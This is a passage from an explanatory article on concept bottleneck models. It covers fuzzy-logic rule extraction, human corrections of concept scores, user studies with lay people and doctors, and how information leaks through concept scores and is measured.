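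Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, the model uses fuzzy logic, which extends AND, OR and NOT to such values. In this version, NOT x is 1 − x, AND takes the smallest value and OR takes the largest. Suppose a fruit scores 0.8 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow". The two networks mark "soft" as irrelevant, "round" as negated and "yellow" as positive, so the rule for "banana" is "NOT round AND yellow". "NOT round" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "yellow" is 0.9, so the rule's value is the smaller of the two, 0.8.

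Scores don't have to be rounded, so small differences between them are kept. Taking the minimum also keeps a rule's value from shrinking just because the rule has many literals. Ten literals at 0.9 give 0.9, whereas the product version of fuzzy AND, which multiplies the values, would give 0.35. But one badly wrong score can still make the whole rule's value too low, since a literal at 0.1 limits the result to at most 0.1 in either version.

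On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the Deep Concept Reasoner reached 97.4% accuracy without being given concept labels or rules. Four systems that were given the correct rules in advance reached 97.2% to 98.0%. The Deep Concept Reasoner learned, for example, that a sum of 17 means the digits are a nine and an eight, in either order. On other tasks, it improved on interpretable models by up to about 25% in ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores rank positive examples above negative ones.

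The gain was largest where the embeddings held more information than the scores, which points to a weakness. The rule shows how the model got from the scores to the class, but the choice of rule depends on the embeddings, which nobody can read. Suppose an unripe banana scores 0.1 for "yellow". If the embeddings still indicate a banana, the role network can negate the concept and produce "NOT round AND NOT yellow", which has a value of 0.8. The arithmetic is correct and the reader can check it, but the model effectively decided the class when it picked the rule. In the extreme case, the model could mark every concept as irrelevant. An empty AND counts as true, so the model would predict the class regardless of the scores.

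Rounding the rules for all training images and joining them with OR gives one rule per class. On the tasks with known rules, the selected rounded rules disagreed with the fuzzy ones in at most 0.02% of cases. But these tasks have very few or very clear concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that such global rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. *CLMN* (2025), which applies similar role and relevance networks to text, warns that a classifier using only the learned rules would perform badly because it leaves much of the feature vectors unused.

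### Logic gates between the concepts and the classes

LogicCBM, by Vemuri and colleagues, uses the same logical units for every input. They start from the observation that a linear class predictor can't express some simple relationships. For example, an arctic fox has white or brown fur depending on the season, but a weighted sum with positive weights for both colours is highest for an animal with both.

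The model adds a layer of logic neurons between g and the final linear layer. Each neuron takes two concepts, a and b, and computes all 16 two-input logic gates in fuzzy form. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each gate has a learned weight, the weights add up to 1, and the neuron outputs the largest weighted result. The linear layer combines the neurons' outputs into a total for each class.

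With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, XOR gives 0.74 and OR gives 0.92. If the neuron has learned weights of 0.7 for XOR and 0.3 for OR, the weighted values are 0.52 and 0.28, so the output comes from XOR. For a second image with a = b = 0.9, the weighted values are 0.13 and 0.30, so the output comes from OR. The label "XOR" would therefore be wrong for the second image, and such a label is reliable only when one gate has nearly all the weight.

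LogicCBMs had the highest accuracy among the bottleneck models that Vemuri and colleagues compared:

| Model | CUB | AwA2 (animals) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with a linear class predictor | 75.20% | 88.81% | 55.39% |
| Bottleneck with a small neural network as class predictor | 72.63% | 89.15% | 65.00% |
| LogicCBM, 16 gates | 81.13% | 90.04% | 68.46% |
| LogicCBM, 8 simplest gates | 63.32% | 86.39% | 59.45% |

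On SUN, a collection of scenes in more than 500 categories, the logic layer did no better than the linear version. Both reached about 85%.

Vemuri and colleagues take the drop with eight gates as evidence that gate variety matters. Limits on what the model can express can't alone explain the drop, because every fuzzy gate of this kind is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab, and the eight remaining gates still provide all four terms. Given enough neurons on the same pair of concepts, the linear layer could rebuild XOR from them. The eight-gate model also did much worse on birds than the plain linear bottleneck, even though it could still use the gates that pass a single concept through unchanged. Difficulty in training, or too few neurons per pair, may explain part of the drop.

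Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so the researchers used random pairs. This makes the predicates harder to interpret. One for the grasshopper sparrow is "grey primary colour XOR olive belly", whose two concepts were paired at random rather than because of anything about the bird. Another, for the ringed kingfisher, is "spotted wings IMPLIES black upper parts". Every bird without spotted wings satisfies it, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false.

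The results are clearer when the true logic is known. For XOR of two concepts, a LogicCBM learned a single gate with 16 parameters, while the Deep Concept Reasoner needed 180 parameters and expressed XOR as "(c1 AND NOT c2) OR (NOT c1 AND c2)". On artificial scenes whose classes were defined by logical formulas over shapes, LogicCBMs made no errors on the three reported formulas, while the Deep Concept Reasoner had error rates of 0.4% to 1.7%. LogicCBMs had an advantage because these formulas used gates that are built into them.

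When trained directly on CUB's human concept labels, without images, the logic layer classified 64% of the birds correctly. The full model, which had to estimate the concepts from photographs, reached 81.13%. Some of the difference could come from noise in the labels for individual photographs, which a decoder can average out. But the decoder's scores may also contain information about the species that the named concepts don't, in which case the predicates' names wouldn't fully describe what they capture.

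### Choosing among rules in 2026

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, let the class predictor choose from a fixed number of formulas. A selector network selects a formula based on the input, and the formula computes the class from the concept scores. The formulas can be weighted sums or any expressions built from operations the user is willing to read, such as addition and multiplication. With many concepts, such formulas outperformed strict true-or-false logic by up to 65%. Errors building up in long ANDs could explain this gap, because a wrong concept can make an AND false but only shifts a weighted sum.

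A person can read all the formulas before anyone uses the model, which isn't possible when a model generates a new rule for each image. However, the choice of formula remains opaque because, as in the Deep Concept Reasoner, the selector works from the raw input rather than the named concepts.

Experts sometimes know the rules already. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that specialists wrote for identifying bees and finds the one that best fits an image, allowing for mistakes by both the classifier and the concept predictors. The method first measures how often each predictor is wrong. For each rule, it then adds up the probability of every combination of true concepts that would satisfy the rule and could have produced the observed predictions. It multiplies this sum by the probability that the classifier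 would return the observed label if the rule's class were correct.

An invented case with two sparrows shows the effect. The rule for the white-throated sparrow is "white throat AND NOT striped breast", and the rule for the song sparrow is the reverse. The predictors report neither feature, so a strict match would reject both rules. Suppose that each feature is present in half of all birds and that the predictors answer "no" with these probabilities:

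| Feature | "No" when the feature is present | "No" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| White throat | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Striped breast | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Using the concepts alone, the first rule scores (0.30 × 0.5) × (0.90 × 0.5) = 0.0675 and the second scores (0.95 × 0.5) × (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.0238, which gives the first 74% of the total. If the classifier also returned "white-throated sparrow", as it does for 90% of white-throated sparrows and 10% of song sparrows, the first rule's share rises to 96%.

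This prevents one unreliable concept from ruling out the right explanation. But it can produce an explanation that mentions a white throat the predictor didn't detect, partly because the classifier had already predicted that species. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule doesn't reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision. They also caution that the percentages aren't true probabilities, since rules that name different concepts use different evidence. In rules made only of ANDs, each added concept multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, which favors shorter rules.

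Known rules can also train the decoder. In *Learning to Reason* (2026), designers supply rules that link each class to several supporting concepts but provide no labels for those concepts. Because the model evaluates the rules in fuzzy logic, a wrong class prediction produces a correction for every concept score involved, which trains the decoder g. The rules constrain which combinations of scores are acceptable, but they can't by themselves guarantee that the output named "white throat" responds to throats. If two concepts always appear together in the rules, g can swap them without changing any class prediction.

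## Explaining and correcting a prediction through its concepts

An extracted rule covers many photographs, but a user deciding about a single photograph wants to know which concepts the model detected, how much each one counted, and whether the predicted class would change if one of them were wrong. A bottleneck can show all three. The user can also overwrite a concept's score and have f recompute the class, which researchers call an intervention.

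### One prediction, taken apart

As an invented example, suppose a linear f predicts whether a bird is a white-throated sparrow. It adds a constant of −1.5 (the bias) to the weighted scores and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function. The bird's white throat is in deep shadow, so g gives the white-throat concept a score of only 0.2.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Probability if set to 0 | Probability if set to 1 |
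|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white throat | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| striped breast | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| cone-shaped bill | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

A concept's contribution is its weight times its score. The three contributions and the bias add up to −0.35, which gives a probability of 0.41, so the model predicts "no". When f is linear, these terms account for the whole calculation from scores to class.

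The last two columns show how the prediction would change if a concept's score changed. If the bill were not cone-shaped, the probability would fall to 0.22. If the user sees the white throat and sets its score to 1, the total becomes 2 − 0.15 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.25, the probability rises to 0.78, and the answer changes to "yes".

The contributions alone wouldn't have led the user to the throat. Each one measures a score's effect relative to a score of zero, so a concept that g missed gets a small contribution however much it matters. Contributions are more useful for finding concepts that g detected wrongly. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model classified a photograph as a barbershop, mainly because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop". The photograph showed no such sign, and setting the score to zero corrected the class.

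These answers describe how f behaves and may not hold for real birds. For example, setting "striped breast" to 1 leaves the other scores unchanged, even if no real species has that combination of features. The answers also don't test g. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore distinguish overwriting a score from editing the input itself, for example by enhancing faint dots in a photograph of skin until the decoder detects them.

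Interventions can fix many errors if the corrections are right. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* raised the score of every concept labelled as present in each ImageNet test photograph. This fixed 41.08% of the wrong predictions and made 2.67% of the right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. Because right predictions were far more common, the new errors offset about 2.2 of the 7.5 percentage points gained.

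### Which concept to check first

Nobody wants to check 112 concepts for every bird. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to choose the order, including these:

- **Uncertainty** picks the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. In the example above, this is the white throat.
- **Contribution** picks the concept with the largest score times slope, where the slope is how fast f's output changes with the score. This is the bill, which g had already scored correctly.
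- **Expected change** picks the concept whose correction would, on average, change the class probabilities most.

If s is a concept's score, y is the current set of class probabilities, and y₀ and y₁ are the probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1, the expected change is

(1 − s) · D(y₀ ‖ y) + s · D(y₁ ‖ y),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For the sparrow, this gives 0.070 for the throat, 0.018 for the breast and 0.009 for the bill. The method treats s as the probability that the concept is present, so it depends on well-calibrated scores.

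On the CUB birds, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts per photograph in random order to halve the species error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with clinical concepts, expected change worked best, though its lead over random order was smaller. Computing expected change requires 2k + 2 runs of f, or 226 for 112 concepts, but these take little time compared with an expert's work. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of photographs, so that hard cases got more of them, worked better than giving each photograph the same number.

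The results for birds make intervention look more powerful than it usually is. Correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB but left it at about 29% on SkinCon. All birds of a species share the same CUB labels, so entering all of them amounts to naming the species. Shared labels can also cause accurate corrections to produce wrong predictions. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that entering "white" for those few could produce the wrong species, while entering "black" produced the right one.

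Another common practice is to enter zero for any concept that isn't visible. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which g had predicted every concept correctly, so intervention should have had no effect. The species error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black wing is still black when it is hidden, so a user who can't see the wing should leave the predicted score unchanged.

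### When the person correcting is wrong

These experiments took the corrections from the dataset's labels, so the simulated expert always agreed with them. A real user might mistake a grey throat for a white one, and the same jump from 0.41 to 0.78 would then create an error. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that gain more from correct interventions also lose more from incorrect ones.

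Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of mistaken corrections using computer-drawn robots of two fictional types. A known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. They trained a bottleneck on the seven concepts used in the rule and compared three sources of corrections. One was always right, one simulated a person who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and one was a large language model that was given the picture. The table shows how often the bottleneck correctly identified the robot's type.

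| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated person, 80% right | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

A conventional network without concepts reached 88%. The bottleneck did slightly better than this when the simulated person checked one concept, but checking more removed the advantage. This is probably because the first check was usually of a concept the decoder handled badly, while later checks replaced scores that were more reliable than the person's answers.

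The language model was about as accurate as the simulated person overall, but it was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept the decoder most often got wrong. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sources' answers for knees alone, the benefits of their corrections swapped too. An expert's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be.

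Correcting concepts does not fix every error. In another version, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck classified about 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was still about two percentage points below the conventional network's. When CLIP had supplied the concept labels, setting the concepts to their true values even reduced accuracy, from 71.9% to 53.6%, because f had learned to use extra information in the concept scores.

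A model can also learn when to defer to a human. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) give each concept predictor and the class predictor an extra output for deferring. During training, a wrong answer incurs a penalty of 1, whether it comes from the model or the human, and deferring adds a penalty of λ. Deferring therefore reduces the expected penalty only if the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than λ. If λ is 0.1, a model that is 85% likely to be right should defer to a person who is 97% likely to be right, but not to one who is 90% likely.

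For one photograph of a sparrow, this system asked about five of the 112 concepts, including the colour of underparts partly hidden by grass. The simulated human got some wrong, but the answers still corrected the predicted species. Across the bird data as a whole, however, asking about concepts brought no advantage over asking only about the species. The simulated answers were too unreliable, having been generated from the uncertainty that CUB's annotators had recorded.

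Asking about the class is also better than asking about a concept when the concepts are incomplete. In Pugnana and colleagues' test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the concepts couldn't distinguish deer from cats, so no answer about a concept could show which of the two was in a photograph.

Checking a few concepts can still save work when the concepts are easy to verify. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided and pass the rest to a person. On blurred images, the standard bottleneck decided 58.8% of the boards by itself, compared with 4.3% for a network without concepts. When a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, the bottleneck decided 70.6%. After subtracting the effort of checking,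 the share of work saved rose from 58.8% to 66.6%. Checking all 27 concepts let the model decide 88.5% of the boards but saved no more work.

### How many concepts people can handle

A simulated corrector never gets tired or overlooks an item on a long list. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such a list, which uses 37 weighted concepts, from +4.2 for "bed" to −0.1 for "flower", to explain why a model classified a scene as a bedroom.

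In one study, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs of scenes. Most participants also got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see. The interface used these answers to compute a score for each of four possible scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

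| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | Not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer concept lists took participants more time and led them to miss more concepts, without improving their guesses. Even with eight concepts, participants missed more than a quarter of those present, which would make many of them unreliable at correcting the model. The concept lists were also barely more useful than the example images for predicting the model's answer.

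Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mostly from a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The recognition results don't support a limit of 32 in particular, since performance had already dropped at 16.

### Emails and sparrows: two experiments with 705 people

Recognising concepts is only useful if it leads to better decisions. Bogani and colleagues tested this in the two studies for which they built their email and sparrow decoders. They kept each bottleneck to six concepts to limit the mental effort, and randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support:

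- no help from the model
- the model's predicted label
- the label and the concepts, shown as blue boxes if detected and grey boxes if not
- the same display, with concepts that the participant could switch on or off to see whether the label changed

Each participant classified ten items, either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. The model was right on eight of the ten, and participants received no feedback. The most accurate people in each group earned a small bonus as an incentive.

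| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. (A difference is significant here if, after correcting for multiple comparisons, chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.) For sparrows, fixed and editable concepts were each significantly better than no support, while the label alone was not. But neither kind of concept support was significantly better than the label alone, so the studies don't show an overall benefit from adding concepts to a label.

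The best groups also did only slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Concepts can add much only if they help people notice when the model is wrong.

The email results provide some evidence that fixed concepts can help people when the model is wrong. On emails the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.047). The sparrow results don't show the same benefit. The published averages imply that, on photographs the model got wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts. Rounding makes these estimates uncertain by about five points, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on those photographs. With sparrows, support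 clearly helped only when the model was right.

### Who edits the concepts, and whether it helps

Participants mostly used the editing function as intended, changing 33% of the sparrow concepts the model had got wrong but only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The smaller gap for emails makes sense, since the researchers also agreed less often when labelling them.

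Editing concepts was associated with more accurate answers only for sparrows. People were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed at least one concept and 79% of those where they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding them raises accuracy with editable sparrow concepts from 83% to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). On photographs the model got wrong, accuracy rises from 60% to 65%.

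This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the people who chose to edit may already have been more motivated. The label-only group also contained less motivated people, but nobody could identify and remove them. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, since removing non-editors from the email study didn't raise accuracy. That argument assumes that motivation matters equally in both tasks, but careful people may gain more from looking closely at a bird than from rereading an email.

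The sparrow study also excluded 209 of 551 participants before the analysis for failing attention checks or frequently switching to other browser tabs, compared with 38 of 401 in the email study. The results therefore describe fairly attentive users.

Editing may have made people more doubtful of the model. When the analysis excluded people who never edited, the group with editable concepts agreed less strongly than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Their median rating was 3.5 rather than 4 for emails, and 4 rather than 5 for sparrows. This was one of eight questions about trust, and the overall trust score didn't differ significantly. Some doubt may be justified, because the email decoder often missed requests to open an attachment. In the sparrow study, people with editable concepts were more confident in their own answers than people without help.

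Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is difficult for the user, the concepts are easy to identify and the user interacts with them. The results of the two studies are consistent with this conclusion but don't show how much each condition matters, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. The researchers had also picked sparrow photographs in which every concept was visible and had checked the labels by hand, so users had less reason to be confused than they would have had with ordinary CUB photographs.

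### Doctors and card players

There is much less evidence from experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin photographs each. A bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts gave a second opinion, and it was right on 70% of these photographs. All participants could change the concept scores with sliders, and half also saw heat maps.

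Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The participants who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, and the difference was far from significant. Their changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate but not the model's diagnoses, which suggests that f weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. No group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

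Furby and colleagues also argue that intervening helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases where they intervened, close to its true accuracy of 70%, and in 81.8% of the cases where they did not. But the model gave that diagnosis before doctors moved any sliders, so they may have intervened because they already disagreed with it.

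In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Players made significantly better choices when they saw the concepts, such as the total value of their hand, than when they saw only the suggested move. Being able to intervene by changing the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. With a deliberately weakened model, players who intervened chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have intervened but didn't. The groups had only 13 people each, and players again decided for themselves whether to intervene.

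Recent medical work still relies mainly on simulated doctors. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept prediction in cancer images with the recorded label. This raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The test assumes that the doctor knows which predictions are wrong, and the paper leaves trials with radiologists to future work. *ReCAP* (2026) presents a method for choosing which medical finding to check next when the concept predictors make mistakes. It also notes that a correct diagnosis doesn't imply a reliable explanation. A doctor who uses the diagnosis to judge whether the concepts are right could therefore leave wrong ones uncorrected.

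## Concept scores that carry more than their concepts

Correcting a model's concepts can make it less accurate even when every correction is right. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on photographs of 25 CUB species, one with human concept labels and one with labels derived from CLIP. When they set every concept to its annotated value, the model with human labels improved from 39.6% to 70.6% accuracy, while the CLIP-based model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CLIP-based model had relied on leakage, which is information in its scores that the concept names don't describe. These figures come from one training run of each model.

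### One bit too many

The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A, usually measured in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the decoder's value for it and Y the class. The concept leaks if the decoder's value reveals more about the class than the true value does:

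I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls this task leakage. Another kind, interconcept leakage, occurs when the decoder's value for one concept reveals more about a second concept than the first concept's true value would.

Suppose two equally common species both have plain breasts, but g scores "striped breast" at 0.1 for every bird of species A and 0.3 for every bird of species B.

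| | Species A | Species B | Information about the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concept | Absent | Absent | 0 bits |
| Score, rounded at 0.5 | Absent | Absent | 0 bits |
| Score, unrounded | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 bit |

The class predictor f can identify the species every time by checking whether the score is above 0.2. A person reading the explanation would see "no stripes" for both birds and couldn't tell why the model classified them differently. The gap between the scores might come from the birds' size, their bills or the background.

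Correct interventions can also lower accuracy. If someone looked at the birds, confirmed that neither has stripes, and entered 0 for both, f would predict "species A" every time, and its accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the tumour grade score also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread that the model uses.

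The decoder can leak without having learned anything about the classes. Species B might have faint markings that make g less certain, so that a score of 0.3 accurately reflects its uncertainty. An f trained on g's scores can still use the difference in scores to tell the species apart. If f is instead trained independently, on true concept labels, the concept is zero for both species, so nothing in the training data would lead f to put a cut-off at 0.2.

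### Why high concept accuracy doesn't rule it out

In the example, g is right about the stripes in every photograph, since both scores are below 0.5. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces the problem to the training objective. The concept loss only requires a concept's value to be sufficient, meaning that the concept can be recovered from it. The value need not be minimal, so it can also contain other information. In the worst case, it could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective.

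When the value is a single score, cross-entropy pushes it towards 0 for an absent concept, but the push can be too weak to keep class information out of the score. Raising species B's score from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.251 to the concept loss for its birds, or 0.126 on average over both species. But f can then tell the species apart almost with certainty instead of guessing, which cuts the class loss from ln 2 = 0.693 to nearly 0. In joint training, this leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 5.5. Scores of 0.10 and 0.12 could lower the total loss up to a λ of about 60, although f would need very large weights to use such a small gap.

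Parisini and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Leakage fell as they raised λ but never reached zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models could start to learn the classes badly.

They also compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. dSprites, like Shapes3d, contains computer-drawn shapes, and TabularToy is a table of artificial numbers. The last column shows how much lower a model's accuracy is, with every concept set to its true value, than that of the same kind of f trained on true concepts.

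| Dataset | Concept values and λ | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Probabilities, 0.1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| Shapes3d | Probabilities, 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 67.4 points |
| dSprites | Logits, 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites | Logits, 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| TabularToy | Probabilities, 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
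| TabularToy | Logits, 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |

On Shapes3d, both models looked perfect until someone corrected their concepts.

### What each form of concept value lets through

Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, they showed that continuous values (probabilities or logits) let f exploit information about other concepts or the class. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) add that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage, though less of it, in true-or-false concepts. Havasi and colleagues (2022) linked leakage to concept lists that don't fully determine the class and introduced hard bottleneck models, in which f receives only rounded values.

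Parisini and colleagues state that hard models can't leak at all. This seems to contradict the 2021 finding, partly because they reserve "hard" for models that also train f on true concept labels, so f can't learn from g's mistakes. Mistakes are the only way true-or-false values can leak, since a correct value is identical to the true concept. If g marked every bird of species B as striped, the rounded values would separate the species, but concept accuracy would drop to 50% and expose the problem. With 112 concepts, however, a few consistent mistakes could identify a species while barely affecting average accuracy.

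Later designs give f more than one number per concept.

| Form of concept | What f receives | What replaces it when a person corrects the concept |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0 or 1 | The correct value |
| Score | A probability or logit | A fixed number |
| Probability distribution | A vector drawn from a distribution that depends on the image | A fixed vector for "present" or "absent" |
| Concept embedding | A mixture of two vectors that depend on the image | One of those two vectors |
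| Score with a side channel | The score and some unnamed features | A fixed number, while the unnamed features stay |

Replacing a logit with a fixed number requires a convention for choosing that number, because no finite logit represents certainty. Koh and colleagues used the 5th or 95th percentile of the logits.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022 to recover the accuracy that bottlenecks lose. For each concept, the decoder produces one vector for "present", one for "absent" and a score ĉ. It then mixes the two vectors as ĉ × (present vector) + (1 − ĉ) × (absent vector) and passes the result to f.

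Suppose that both species now get a score of 0.1 for "striped breast" and the same present vector, (4, 1), but that the absent vector is (0, 5) for species A and (0, 7) for species B. The mixtures are (0.4, 4.6) and (0.4, 6.4), so f can separate the species by the second number, even though the score no longer contains the leak. If a person changes the score to 0, f receives (0, 5) or (0, 7) and can still separate them. Correct interventions therefore do little damage, and training prepares the model for them by randomly setting some concepts to their true values. But a good response to corrections is then no longer evidence that the model relies only on its concepts.

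Probabilistic bottleneck models, which represent each concept as a distribution, lose the extra information in their concept scores when someone intervenes to correct a concept, because the replacement vector is the same for every photograph. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot task, the accuracy of such a model with an incomplete concept list fell from 86.1% to 83.3% after up to three correct interventions per robot. It returned to 86.1% only after interventions had corrected every concept on the robots selected for intervention.

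A side channel is the most obvious way for information to bypass the concepts. Hybrid models add unnamed image features to the bottleneck, and some post-hoc bottlenecks add a similar connection to regain accuracy. Setting "striped breast" to 0 doesn't change the side channel, so f can still predict the same species if the unnamed features already identify it.

### Measuring what leaks

Parisini and colleagues turn the definition of leakage into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept:

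CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the class. For the two species with scores of 0.1 and 0.3, CTL equals (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A companion score, ICL, measures interconcept leakage by comparing how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do.

To test CTL, Parisini and colleagues trained models with different amounts of leakage in eight settings and compared the score with the shortfall after correcting every concept. The correlation ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on one version of Shapes3d, and was 0.72 on CUB. Correlations for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. These results support CTL for models whose concepts are single numbers, but they can't validate it for concept embedding models, because the team also found that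 embedding models with more leakage can respond better to corrections.

Makonnen and colleagues measure I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the predicted concepts add about the class once all the true concepts are known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare how well the two predict the class.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features per example. Some features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the predicted scores and the class. As they moved features from the leaking group to the concept group, the estimate fell in nearly every setting, as it should. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most stable estimates. A few estimates were negative, although true mutual information cannot be, so one can place little trust in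 small estimates from limited data.

The two measures can disagree, as a pair of invented cases shows:

- The concept list also includes "white throat", which only species A has. The score for "striped breast" still has a CTL of 1. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives 0, because the true value of "white throat" already identifies the species.
- There are four equally common species, a large and a small one with stripes and a large and a small one without. "Striped breast" is the only concept, but its score responds to size alone. The score gives one bit about the species, exactly as much as the true concept would, so its CTL is 0. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives one bit, because size adds to what stripes reveal.

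Both measures describe the information available in the concept values, but the model may not use all of it. To test what it uses, Skirzyński and colleagues replace a model's concept values with its own answers, rounded to true or false. The concepts keep their meanings, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding the original values. The table gives results for the robot task with the incomplete concept list. The leakage scores come from one training run, and the last column covers only the robots on which the researchers intervened.

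| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy when given its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The standard bottleneck had some leakage in its scores but lost no points, because its f was trained on true concept labels. The energy-based model had almost no measured leakage but still lost six points. This model predicts the class from the image and uses its concepts only when someone corrects them, so its concept values didn't have to contain extra information about the class. A leakage score near zero therefore doesn't prove that predictions depend on the concepts.

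### Removing the extra information

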